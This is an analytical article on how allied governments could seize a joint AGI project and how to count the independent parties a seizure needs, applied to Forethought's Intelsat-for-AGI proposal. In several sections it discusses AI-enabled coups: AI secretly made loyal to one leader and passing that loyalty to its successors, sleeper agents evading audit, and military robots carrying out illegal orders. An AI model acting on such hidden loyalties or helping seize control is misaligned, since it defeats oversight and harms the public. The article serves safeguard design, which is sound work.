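# Capture of a multinational AI project by a bloc of allied member states

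## What would it mean for allied states to capture a joint AI project?

In a joint AI project, several governments together fund and oversee the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful mental work that people can do, although authors differ on the exact threshold. People propose joint projects mostly because they worry that a single government with exclusive control of AGI might use it to rule without the voters, courts, soldiers and civil servants who hold governments in check today. If several governments share control, each can stop the others.

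Member states can keep each other from taking over a joint AI project only if they want to. Proposals mostly name close allies as founders, which leaves open the possibility of bloc capture, where allies take over the project together or ignore a takeover by one of them.

### How control of advanced AI could become political power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain the mechanism in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The report considers AI that surpasses top human experts in skills needed for a coup, such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. It identifies three risk factors.

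AI systems could be made loyal to the leaders of an institution. Even a dictator today needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can all refuse to cooperate. A leader who replaces enough of them with AI systems that answer to him alone no longer has to worry about that. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, and they think there will be pressure for systems that obey the law. But a head of state who commands the army has a respectable reason to demand that military systems obey him. Rules for when a machine should disobey are also hard to write, and a war scare could cut testing short. In one of their scenarios, an army buys robots that must follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first, and the robots carry out some illegal orders.

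AI could also have hidden loyalties. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company replaces most of the staff with obedient AI and tells it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. That generation passes the same loyalty on to its successors, and eventually one of them passes an army's tests and goes into service. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them, though according to the report, present-day deception of this sort is basic and easy to discover. It is unclear whether detection will keep up, because auditors may have weaker AI than the laboratory they inspect, or too little access to its training data.

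The remaining factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. Rising costs, accelerating progress and government centralisation could leave only a few leading projects. Within each, automation would reduce the number of researchers who need access to the best models, perhaps until only the senior leaders do. Those leaders could use the models to design weapons without human engineers who might blow the whistle, or to hack the autonomous weapons that an army already fields. They might not need a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest from intervening. Exclusive access also makes the other two factors more dangerous, because the person with the best AI can plant loyalties that nobody else can find.

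These claims rest on argument and scenarios, and they assume AI far more capable than anything that existed when the report came out in April 2025. The two loyalty problems also require governments and armies to deploy such systems. The report is mostly about coups inside one country, whereas in a joint project the plotter could be a member government that wants power over its partners or over everyone else. The mechanisms still carry over fairly directly. A member that holds the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with enough computing power can run) has access to the AI. One that controls training can plant a loyalty, and one that controls the audit can leave that loyalty undetected.

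The report advises governments to avoid a single centralised project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and to coup-proof any plan for one. A joint project would be centralised if it absorbed its members' separate efforts.

### The first AGI project as a world government

The stakes are higher still if the first project to build AGI ends up running the world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note its author calls a work in progress, gives the argument in two steps.

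If developers can make AI follow whatever values they choose, somebody has to choose those values. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board final authority over the AI's constitution, including any changes to it. If there is also a large intelligence explosion, in which AGI quickly leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human experts), the project might automate almost the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. Unless other actors quickly restrain the project, the board would then decide what happens next, including whether to give power back.

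How likely this is depends on how fast the explosion goes, how long it lasts, and how much the project can do without outside suppliers. The note claims only that nobody can rule out an explosion that is fast, sustained and concentrated. The likelihood also depends on who builds the AI. A company answers to a government that has far more hard power and can monitor it and intervene. A single government has foreign rivals, who could threaten war or withhold chipmaking components until they get the weights. A consortium of governments faces the weakest outside checks because it has more hard power than any one member, could contain the whole semiconductor supply chain, and leaves fewer potential adversaries outside.

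Forethought prefers a project run by several governments to one run by a single government because, if a member becomes more authoritarian, the others can oppose it. But each country that joins also leaves one fewer outside the project to oppose it. If the internal checks fail, there may be nobody left who can resist, so a joint project depends more on its internal checks than a national project does.

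The note also argues for a coalition of democracies over a project of all countries, partly because the United States is unlikely to give up so much power. The other reason is that moving from one ruler to a coalition that represents a hundred million people increases the number represented by roughly eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one more. That arithmetic assumes that the coalition's citizens keep their political influence. After a bloc capture, the only people represented might be the handful of officials who carried it out, and it is far from clear that they would still answer to their voters. The note cites a survey in which 64% of people across 24 countries thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join a project, the figure was much lower but still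 31%.

### Why allies might count as one party

The hope behind a joint project is that a seizure would need too many people to succeed. A plotter would have to recruit, deceive or get past many governments and the staff who answer to them, any of whom might refuse or raise the alarm. Human soldiers protect democracies in much the same way when they refuse to fire on their own parliament.

The doubt is about how many separate decisions are really involved. Two groupings matter most here:

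- Five Eyes is the intelligence-sharing arrangement of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It grew out of British and American codebreaking in the Second World War.
- NATO, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization, is a defence alliance of North American and European states, which Sweden joined as the 32nd member in 2024. Its members agree to treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all.

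Neither arrangement obliges a government to help an ally seize anything, and NATO's treaty lets each member decide what help to send even after an attack. But these governments plan together and share intelligence, and many rely on the United States for their defence. Unlike China, an allied government might see a seizure led by the United States as something to join, or at least as not worth breaking with the United States over.

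But Forethought's coup report points out that someone who takes power with loyal AI can then discard even their closest allies. The same applies to states, because a junior partner has no obvious way to enforce its claim to a share of the gains once the senior partner controls the AI systems. An ally that foresees this might resist more strongly than its treaties suggest.

### An invented case

A *seizure* means taking control of the project's AI systems, in breach of the project's rules, to gain power over the other members or the outside world. An *allied bloc* is a group of member states likely to take the same side in a seizure because of standing defence or intelligence ties. An *independent party* is a state, bloc or person whose decision to join a seizure does not simply follow from another participant's decision. A *critical role* is a post whose holder can enable or stop a seizure,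 for instance by holding a key to the model weights or controlling training, computing power, security or audit.

A hypothetical project has six members: Verran, Tole, Marsk, Ister, Quill and Osmar. Each government holds one key to the weights, and any four keys can release a copy in an emergency. Verran is the big military power. Tole and Marsk host its bases, get most of their intelligence from it, and have followed its lead in every crisis for decades.

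Verran's government invents an emergency to take a copy of the AI for itself. Formally, it needs three other governments to agree. But Tole and Marsk will do what Verran does, so it only has to persuade one more, say Ister. All four governments then turn their keys, but only two of them have decided independently.

The head of security can lock down the data centre, so that post is a critical role, as holding the keys is. If a Quill official holds the post, the plotters have another person to deal with. If a Marsk official holds it and takes orders from home, the plotters may not. But if the Marsk official might refuse those orders, she is an independent party despite her nationality. Likewise, if Tole's cabinet really might say no to Verran, Tole is an independent party, however friendly the two are. Counting independent parties is difficult mostly because the definition requires a yes or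 no answer, while independence in real alliances is closer to a probability.

### Other ways to lose a joint project

A bloc capture differs from a seizure by one member state because some of the governments that ought to raise the alarm are part of the plot. If Verran sends its own troops into the data centre and shares the weights with nobody, its allies are victims and have every reason to protest and retaliate. A government can take part in a bloc capture just by knowingly permitting it, as Tole would if its auditors saw a copy of the weights leave the building and it told them to keep quiet.

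The project's own managers could also seize it. Forethought's coup report describes a scenario in which the fictional head of a centralised American project replaces his researchers with AI that obeys him, plants hidden loyalties in military systems and finally declares himself head of state. Alliances matter less here because no government wanted the seizure. If a manager secretly works for his home government, however, a state is seizing the project.

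A bloc could also dominate the project lawfully. With enough votes, it could write the AI's constitution to suit itself and steer computing power towards its own industries. Losing members might find the result hard to tell apart from a seizure. If the board really does have the final say over what the AI obeys, a voting majority could be as valuable as a stolen copy of the weights. The distinction is also less clear in practice, because a lawful vote can make a later seizure easier. For example, a bloc could vote to abolish the audit office and then break the rules a few months later, when nobody is left to check.

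### What exists in December 2026

No allied governments are publicly known to be building AGI together, and companies still develop the leading systems. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* defends competition among companies partly because it "helps prevent a concentration of power". OpenAI is an interested party, but the coup report also puts the risk much higher when a single project develops frontier AI.

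Among the United States and its partners, the nearest arrangement is Pax Silica, which the Trump administration launched in 2025 to secure the supplies that AI depends on. The original *Pax Silica Declaration* opens with reliable supply chains, energy and critical minerals. By June 2026, members included Britain, Germany, Japan, Argentina, Kazakhstan and Qatar, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, and reports complaints that the group is non-binding, lacks focus and does not include Canada and Mexico.

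Ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Anews reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would probably follow a week later. In the declaration, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories agree that sensitive technologies need protection, as do the ports, networks, energy systems and digital platforms behind AI supply chains, and they resolve to set up working groups. Officials at the meeting discussed what five proposed groups could deliver within six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026).

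The declaration's term "super intelligence" can mislead because, as The National explains, the US government now requires that term for AI in general. The declaration does not create a laboratory or give anyone shared control of a model. Its signatories only partly overlap with the older alliances. Three of the ten belong to Five Eyes, and only the United States and the United Kingdom belong to NATO.

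Other schemes pool resources for research. The United States and 16 other countries endorsed an initiative on AI for science in October, as reported in IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). Canada has joined Europe's shared supercomputer network, according to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*.

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is closer in form to a joint project. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December, according to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, and the governments plan to offer 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year, or about 11,400 processors running around the clock. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens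 lancent le laboratoire EFAI* lists its subjects as models of the physical world, learning methods, simulation and tools for science, so it is not an AGI project.

The laboratory's structure is still relevant because all seven founding states are NATO members. A consortium of states, which others can join, will be the laboratory's shareholder, while the laboratory will recruit researchers, choose projects and allocate computing time. Libnanews reports that the founders have not yet set up either body or chosen the management, and plan to begin operations in the second quarter of 2027.

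## How do you count the independent parties a seizure requires?

A seizure can require fewer independent parties than the project has members, because allies may decide together and some routes to a seizure do not need the governments' votes.

Cryptocurrency developers have a similar problem. A blockchain is a shared ledger that no single person should control, but the many accounts on it may belong to a few people. In *Quantifying Decentralization* (2017), Srinivasan and Lee proposed measuring a system's decentralization by the smallest number of entities an attacker would have to compromise to control any one of its essential subsystems.

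A joint AI project needs an extra step to deal with alliances:

1. List the routes to a seizure and the functions that each route needs.
2. For each function, list the sets of holders who can perform it.
3. Merge holders who would act together into one party.
4. Find the smallest number of merged parties that can complete any route.

In the invented project from the previous section, Tole and Marsk follow Verran's lead, while Ister, Quill and Osmar decide for themselves. Suppose that Fenn, another close ally of Verran, joins as the seventh member, and that releasing a copy of the weights now takes five keys instead of four. Verran has enough computers to run a stolen copy without help. Assume for now that officials from the four allied states do what Verran wants.

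| Route | Who can complete it | Parties before merging | Parties after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the weights with keys | Any five of the seven governments | 5 | 2 (the bloc and one outsider) |
| Steal the weights | An administrator from Tole and the head of security, from Quill | 2 | 2 (the bloc and Quill's official) |
| Plant a hidden loyalty in training | The head of training, from Verran, and the head of audit, from Marsk | 2 | 1 (the bloc) |

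Seizing the project as a whole requires only one independent party, because the bloc can plant a loyalty and approve its own work. Requiring all seven keys would not change that count, but having an official from Osmar run the audit would raise it to two.

The project looks safer than it is if the analyst forgets a route to seizure or misses an alliance, and more dangerous than it is if the analyst counts allies as one party when they would refuse to help each other.

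### Thresholds and blocking groups

The keys in this example follow a threshold rule, under which any k of n holders can act and fewer cannot. Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) shows how to enforce such a rule mathematically, using curves. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random curve of this type that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, such as the key that decrypts the weights, and gives each holder a different point on it. Any k holders can then combine their points to reconstruct the curve and find the secret. The arithmetic uses whole numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, so k − 1 points reveal nothing about the secret.

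Shamir gives the example of a company whose signature requires three executives, so a dishonest one needs at least two accomplices. This protects the company only if the other executives might refuse. He recommends threshold schemes for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", and the members of a military alliance don't fit that description well.

The invented project has the same numbers as DNSSEC, a real security layer that lets computers check that an internet name leads to the right address. According to *Chapter 3* of an open cryptography textbook from Oregon State University, seven people in different parts of the world keep pieces of DNSSEC's master key in safe-deposit boxes, and any five of them can rebuild the key after a disaster. They would have to meet at a secure data centre in the United States, so a full count would also include whoever controls access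 to it.

If a release needs k of n holders, blocking it takes n − k + 1 refusals, because n − k refusals would still leave the k holders needed to go ahead. It is easy to miscount by one here. In *Part III* of their study of AI chips that enforce international rules, Aarne and Petrie (2025) write that a state needs n − k votes to block a new rule by itself. With seven votes and a threshold of five, that would be two votes, but two refusals still leave five supporters, enough to pass the rule.

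In the invented project, a blocking group therefore needs three holders. Verran's bloc has four keys, one short of the number needed for a release, so it only has to persuade Ister, Quill or Osmar, and it can choose which. Two independent parties, the bloc and one outsider, are enough for a seizure. The three outsiders can block the release only if they all refuse. The bloc alone can veto any release the outsiders want, because its four keys are more than a blocking group needs.

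A bloc with b keys, where b is less than the threshold k, needs k − b outsiders. If those outsiders are independent of each other, the number of parties is 1 + k − b. Before Fenn joined, the bloc had three keys and needed four, which also gives two parties. Adding a member and raising the threshold therefore didn't change the number of parties required.

Raising the threshold without admitting more allies does help:

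| Keys needed, out of seven | Parties needed, if four holders are one bloc | Outsiders who must refuse in order to block |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | Even all three cannot block |
| 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 |

Raising the threshold also makes legitimate decisions harder. At a threshold of seven, a single lost key or stubborn government can block every decision. Aarne and Petrie discuss the same trade-off for their chips, which would accept new rules only with the required governments' signatures. They expect each major state to insist on a veto, because otherwise the others could collude against it, for instance by passing a rule that slows down the type of chip it mostly uses. But if the rules expire regularly and every state can veto new ones, any state can threaten to let everyone's chips lock by refusing to sign.

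One proposed remedy is to let some fraction of the governments extend the old rules. But if an extension needs signatures from any two of three governments, two can still collude to withhold theirs and make demands of the third.

Some posts instead let their holders stop a seizure without anyone's agreement. If each of the seven governments has a switch that shuts down the data centre, the bloc needs all seven to leave theirs alone, unless it can disconnect the switches. This counts as a threshold of seven out of seven, so the bloc needs all three outsiders.

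### When two vetoes count as one

Merging governments has a precedent in how political scientists count who can stop a law. A "veto player" is a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. A constitution might give vetoes to two chambers and a president, but Tsebelis (1995) argued in *Decision Making in Political Systems* that two institutions with the same political composition count as one veto player. Under his absorption rule, Italy had a single institutional veto player despite its two chambers, because the upper chamber had become a duplicate of the lower.

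Five years later, Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, extended the rule to players who are not identical. In a simple example, policies are points on a line, and each player prefers whichever option is nearer to their own favourite. One player's favourite is at 0, another's is at 10, and the current policy is at 15. Both players prefer any point between 5 and 15 to the current policy, so they can agree on any move into this range. A third player with a veto, whose favourite is at 4, also prefers every point in this range to the current policy, so her veto never stops a deal that the other two would make. Tsebelis proves that this holds in any number of dimensions, for any player whose favourite lies within the region that the others' favourites span.

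On this theory, a new member protects the project only if it would refuse some deal that the existing veto holders would accept. If Verran and its worst enemy both have a veto, a moderate country whose preferences fall between theirs adds no protection.

Aarne and Petrie describe hardware that relies on similar reasoning. Every operation on an AI chip would pass through two security processors, one from each of two blocs that distrust each other, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A country outside both blocs could trust the chip as long as it trusted the blocs not to collude. Cheating would require both blocs to cooperate, which counts as two parties however many countries each bloc contains.

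Tsebelis's theory does not transfer perfectly to seizures, because it deals with policies that everybody has to live with, whereas a seizure gives some people power at the expense of others. Two governments may have identical views on trade, defence and AI safety, and each may still want to be the one in charge. Shared opinions are therefore weak grounds for counting them as one party. Evidence that one government follows the other when its own power is at stake would be stronger.

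Even with ordinary laws, it is hard to know when to count several parties as one. In his 1995 article, Tsebelis wrote that the American president, House and Senate should count as one veto player after the 1992 election because they agreed on at least some dimensions, and he reported early signs of an end to deadlock. In 2000 he described them as close together but not identical, and used the differences to explain why President Clinton's ambitious healthcare plan had failed. One party controlled all three, and they could pass smaller measures but not that plan. Allied governments that cooperate on routine matters might likewise split over something as large as a seizure.

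It can also make sense to count one government as several parties. Tsebelis's counting procedure starts with the institutions that have a veto. If a stable majority controls one of them, he counts the parties in that majority instead of the institution. At the end, he removes any player whose veto adds no constraint beyond the others'. If two parties govern Tole in coalition, and either would bring down the government rather than join a seizure, then Verran needs both, and it is a mistake to treat Tole as an extension of Verran.

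Refusals and absences change a threshold as well. Tsebelis describes a parliament of six equal parties, four of which must agree. If one party always votes no, proposals need four of the other five. Similarly, if Osmar would never turn its key for Verran, the bloc has to recruit Ister or Quill. It still needs only one of them, so the number of parties stays at two, but the bloc has fewer candidates.

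Absence has the same effect as refusal when a rule requires a fixed number of votes. When the European Parliament needs an absolute majority of all its members and a quarter of them are away, a proposal needs the votes of two thirds of those present. A rule based only on the number present is much more dangerous. If the invented project required five sevenths of the keyholders present, and Quill and Osmar missed a meeting, the bloc's four keys would be enough, because only four of the remaining five would be needed.

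### Power indices and a priori unions

Game theorists describe this merging more exactly. They define a voting rule by its winning coalitions, the sets of members who can pass a proposal without help. In 1977 Guillermo Owen added "a priori unions", groups into which the analyst sorts the members before the vote, with each member in exactly one group. The groups then become the players in a smaller game, called the quotient game. A set of groups wins the quotient game if all the members in those groups would together have won the original game.

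The four groups in the invented project are the bloc, Ister, Quill and Osmar. The bloc wins with any one of the others, but the other three together lose without it because they have only three keys. The smallest winning coalition therefore has two members, and the four-step count uses that number for the key release.

*Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025) applies this method to the International Monetary Fund. It covers the 188 countries actively represented as of March 2025, whose votes depend on their financial contributions. For day-to-day business, the countries form 25 constituencies, and one director casts all of a constituency's votes. If a decision needs half the votes, nine countries can carry it when each votes separately, while seven constituencies are enough after grouping.

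Merging 188 voters into 25 removes only two parties from the smallest winning coalition, probably because a few countries with large votes supply most of the coalition's votes in both cases. The number of members in a bloc is therefore of little use without knowing how many votes they hold.

The IMF is also an unusually easy case because its rules, unlike an alliance's, make each constituency vote as one. Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues acknowledge that unwritten influences such as informal consensus are hard to model, and a bloc inside a joint project would depend mostly on them.

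The paper focuses mainly on a power index, which measures each member's share of influence. It builds on an index by Dan Felsenthal, who assumed that only the smallest winning coalitions form, that each is equally likely, and that its members share power equally. At the IMF, grouping countries cuts the number with any power from 77 to 38. The United States, Japan, China and Germany then score nearly four times as high as France or the United Kingdom, although all six score about the same when countries vote separately.

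An index of this sort can mislead anyone worried about a seizure, because it measures how the winners would divide the gains rather than how easily they can win. If the seven keyholders in the invented project are all separate, each has a seventh of the power, so the four allies have 57% between them. After the allies merge, every smallest winning coalition consists of the bloc and one outsider, so the bloc's score is half and each outsider's rises from a seventh to a sixth. By this measure the allies lost power by merging, even though they now need only two separate agreements instead of five.

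Different indices of voting power also disagree widely. A United Nations Security Council resolution needs the consent of all five permanent members and at least four of the ten others. Abe (2026), in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games*, reports that a permanent member has about 100 times the power of a non-permanent member on one index, 10 times on another and 2.5 times on a third. Counting the parties avoids this dispute, since a resolution needs nine states whichever index is used. If three of the permanent members always acted together, they would count as one party, and a resolution would need seven parties.

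Abe proposes a measure of how concentrated power is, and assumes that replacing each member with two identical copies halves the concentration. This looks like the opposite of the absorption rule, under which the copies would add nothing. Both can be reasonable, because the answer depends on what "identical" means. Two members may have the same formal rights but use them differently. If Tole would sometimes decline to turn its key after Verran had turned its own, Tole is more than a copy of Verran.

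### What another ally adds

Merging parties is all or nothing, but a small probability model can represent partial alliances. The probabilities in the rest of this section are invented, so only the comparisons between them are meaningful.

Suppose a seizure needs the consent of five keyholders, each of whom has a 10% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all five agree is 0.1 multiplied by itself five times, or 0.00001. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that they decide as one, for example because Verran's government settles the matter for all of them. Otherwise they decide separately. Each keyholder still has a 10% chance of agreeing, but the joint chance is now

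0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.03.

That is about 3,000 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the cases in which the five decide together.

The project could add a sixth keyholder who must also consent. If the sixth is an ally who moves with the others, the joint chance is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.000001, which is still about 0.03. If the sixth is an independent rival with the same 10% chance of agreeing, the joint chance falls to 0.03 × 0.1, or about 0.003. Once the other five have agreed, the ally is almost certain to agree as well, while the rival still has only a 10% chance. A real rival would presumably be even less likely to agree.

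The conclusion doesn't depend much on the 30% figure. If the five had only a 1% chance of deciding as one, the joint chance would still be about 0.001, or 100 times what it would be if they were independent. The correlation becomes minor only when the chance of deciding as one is around 1 in 10,000, where it doubles the joint chance.

The model can also be used to count fractions of a party, roughly. Requiring the agreement of one independent party with a 10% chance of agreeing makes a seizure ten times less likely. By that measure, five allies with a 30% chance of deciding as one count as about one and a half such parties, and adding the independent rival brings the total to about two and a half.

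The model assumes that no ally breaks ranks once the group has made a shared decision, so it understates how well allies can check a seizure. Suppose each of Verran's four followers independently has a 20% chance of pulling out after the decision. The chance that all five go through with the seizure then falls from 3% to about 1.2%. Several allies with real doubts can therefore be a decent check together, although in this example all four reduce the chance of a seizure less than one independent rival would.

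### Parties who are deceived, bypassed or silent

A party can help carry out a seizure without knowing it. If Verran invents an emergency, Ister may turn its key because it believes the emergency is real. Five governments have then acted, but only the bloc has chosen to seize the project, so a count of willing participants gives one. It therefore seems sensible to give both the number of parties who must act and the number who must know they are taking part in a seizure. These numbers will differ most in projects where outsiders cannot check whether an emergency is real.

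Deception can also undo independence without changing anyone's loyalties. Ister, Quill and Osmar might have nothing in common politically, but if they rely on the same satellite pictures, one good forgery could persuade all three to turn their keys.

Coercion is harder to classify. If Verran threatens to cut off Quill's oil, Quill still makes its own decision and might refuse. But the threat makes Quill more likely to agree, so an analyst should consider how much pressure each member could withstand as well as what it wants.

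A plotter can sometimes bypass a veto. In France, President Mitterrand had to share power with a right-wing majority that he opposed. Tsebelis recounts that when Mitterrand refused to sign the government's ordinances, the majority introduced the same bills in parliament as ordinary laws, which he couldn't veto. A joint project's computers could have the same weakness. A machine has to load a model's weights in usable form to run it, so an administrator who can copy them from the machine's memory doesn't need any of the seven keys. In terms of the four steps, this route was left off the list, and projects probably have several like it.

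The count also treats active help and silence alike, although silence is much easier to get. Suppose the bloc has decided to act and each of the three outsiders has a 10% chance of helping. Since the bloc needs only one of them, it has a 27% chance of getting its fifth key. If every outsider also has an alarm that reliably stops the seizure, and each has a 50% chance of keeping quiet, all three keep quiet only 12.5% of the time. The alarms therefore reduce the risk a lot, even though each outsider is five times as likely to keep quiet as to help. This result depends on somebody being able and willing to respond to the alarm, and the outside world may not be.

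Finally, a plotter may not choose the route with the fewest parties. Suppose the bloc can succeed either with Osmar alone or with Ister and Quill together. Osmar detests Verran and has a 1% chance of agreeing. Ister and Quill are both deeply in debt to Verran, and each has an independent 50% chance. The route through Osmar needs two parties and the other needs three, but the larger plot has a 25% chance of getting everyone's agreement, compared with 1% for the smaller one. With even rough estimates of willingness, it is better to use the number of parties as a first filter and then compare routes by the probability that everyone needed will agree.

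Larger plots do have the disadvantage that more people know about them. Verran has to tell two governments instead of one, and if Ister refuses, it can warn Quill and Osmar the same day.

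## How many independent parties do the published designs require?

Proposals for a joint AGI project usually describe its members and purpose in some detail but hardly mention its voting rules. The main exception is "Intelsat for AGI", which the philosopher William MacAskill sets out with a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The plan counts a system as AGI only if it is cheaper than human workers at any level of expertise. Members would agree to stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project.

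Forethought's plan has nine founding countries: the Five Eyes, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. It picks the Five Eyes because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information, and the other four because they are essential to the supply of advanced chips. The United States is one of the nine, and the other eight are its allies or intelligence partners.

MacAskill calls the plan a work in progress and is sure many of the specifics are wrong. A missing clause is therefore something to fix in the next draft and doesn't refute the whole idea.

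### The founders' keys

Under the plan, the project encrypts the model weights and gives each founder a part, if this is technically feasible. Two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, must agree to decrypt the weights. A footnote in the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests using Shamir's secret sharing or something similar.

If all nine governments decide separately, decryption takes six independent parties. If the Five Eyes decide as one, they hold five of the six parts needed, so it takes only two: the bloc and any one of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Blocking takes four refusals, so those four can stop the bloc only if they all refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that each independently has a 90% chance of refusing. All four would then refuse about 66% of the time, and the bloc would get its sixth part about a third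 of the time.

The count depends on who would actually follow whom. If New Zealand would refuse to join a seizure, the bloc has four parts and needs two more governments, which makes three parties. But if Germany would follow the United States as well, the bloc has the six parts it needs without anyone else.

Forethought's plan splits the model weights to guard against defection by the United States, such as taking full control of the data centres after the project creates AGI. The split protects fairly well against the United States acting alone, since it would have to persuade five other governments. The plan has no separate safeguard against the United States and its closest partners acting together.

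A threshold on decryption also protects the weights only while nobody is using them. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, where an administrator might copy the weights from a running machine without any of the founders' parts of the key. The company that trains the model would presumably also have the weights first. The possible contractors Forethought names are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all American or American-owned. The plan also calls for very strong security, which might close these routes. If it doesn't, the United States could get the weights without the help of any other government.

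### Kill switches and data centres

The leaders of every founding member would also have access to kill switches for the data centres. Forethought doesn't specify whether one government could use them without the others' permission.

If any one founder could shut down the project's computers, a plotter that relies on those computers would have to win over or disable all nine founders. Counting the Five Eyes as one party leaves five parties, which is much better than the two needed for the weights. But if a shutdown needed six of the nine founders, the four outside the Five Eyes could not trigger one, and the Five Eyes could keep the computers running by refusing to help. The treaty's wording on shutdowns would therefore decide whether a plotter needs five parties or one.

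The switches also have to work. The United States would host half of the computing power, and it could probably disconnect the switches there before anybody used them. The draft treaty places the other half "on the territory of a Founding Member country or countries", which would allow all of that half to go to Canada. The Five Eyes would then physically hold every computer, and the four members outside the Five Eyes would depend on switches located in Five Eyes countries.

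In Forethought's newsletter edition, MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept the switches. He relays a milder suggestion from Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the AI chips and can destroy its own if it thinks others are breaking the agreement. This would hurt a bloc that needed all the chips, perhaps for one enormous training run, but it would do less against one that already had a finished model and enough chips to run it. The outsiders would be destroying their own computing power while the bloc kept its share.

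The draft treaty includes neither the kill switches nor the split weights, so governments that signed it as it stands could restrain each other only by voting.

### Two-thirds of what?

Each country's votes depend on its ownership share. The United States gets 52%, and the other eight founders together get 15%. Another 10% goes to countries in good standing, roughly those that don't train frontier models without permission or attack members. Non-founding members can buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies may also buy shares, but only countries can vote.

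Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them without anyone else. Major decisions need two-thirds. Forethought does not define the total from which to calculate these two-thirds. It might include unsold shares and those held by companies, or only the shares of countries that can vote. It is also unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes. The possibilities give very different results:

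| Shares that count towards the total | Total | US share of the total | Can the US reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 52% | No |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| All except the 23% for sale | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Only the founders' shares | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

Since 52 is two-thirds of 78, the United States passes the test alone whenever the total is 78 or less. If only shares held by countries count, and the 10% does carry votes, the United States needs other countries' votes only when other governments buy more than one of the 23 percentage points on sale.

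Non-founders would not have a veto even if they bought everything available to them, because the nine founders would still have 67% of the vote, just over the two-thirds they need. Forethought wants China to join as a non-founding member, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make this more likely. But China could not block a united group of founders even if every other non-founder voted with it. It would also have no part of the weights and no kill switch.

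The proposal's main text requires a major decision to have the support of two-thirds of the founders and two-thirds of the votes. At least six founders therefore have to agree, however the shares are counted. If the Five Eyes are treated as one bloc, that bloc still needs at least one more founder, and possibly other votes too.

The voting clause in the draft treaty omits the founders' rule. This is probably an oversight, but it matters because the major decisions in the draft include the constraints on the AI's constitution, the release of weights and amendments to the treaty. When other countries hold few shares, the United States could lawfully rewrite the rules the AI obeys without persuading any of them. Restoring the founders' rule would fix this, although six founders could still amend the treaty to remove the rule that protects the other three.

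In the draft, one example of what the constraints should do is prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. An AI loyal to five countries would satisfy that wording.

The list of major decisions doesn't include choosing the heads of training, security or audit. Those appointments would apparently be up to the United States, with its simple majority, or to the company that wins the contract. Forethought sets no rule on staff nationality, even though it expects foreign staff to matter. It suggests, for example, that allies could threaten to ban their citizens from working on American AI projects. If Americans run both training and audit, the United States can plant a hidden loyalty in the AI without another government's help, so the count of parties required is one before any merging.

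Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) deliberately leaves routine matters to the United States, which would "call the shots day to day", and gives other countries meaningful influence over only a fairly small number of decisions. This makes the United States more likely to join and the project less likely to get bogged down in bureaucracy. The design also assumes that a seizure could happen only through one of the major decisions, but control of routine security or auditing might be enough.

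One part of the plan could make the allies a better check. Forethought suggests that a small group of other democracies form a coalition before negotiating with the United States, to gain bargaining power. If all eight also stood together against a seizure, the United States would have to win over the whole coalition. That would reduce the number of independent parties required from six to two, but the United States could no longer look for the five governments most willing to go along with it. The lower number could well be safer in this case, because the allies would be loyal to each other rather than to the plotter.

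### The votes in the original Intelsat

Something like this happened in the 1960s, when governments set up the original Intelsat to own and run a global network of communications satellites. The European governments negotiated as a bloc to strengthen their position, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight.

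The interim agreement of 1964 gave the United States 60.1% of the votes, based on estimates of how much each country would use the system, and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so the United States needed at least four more percentage points from Europe.

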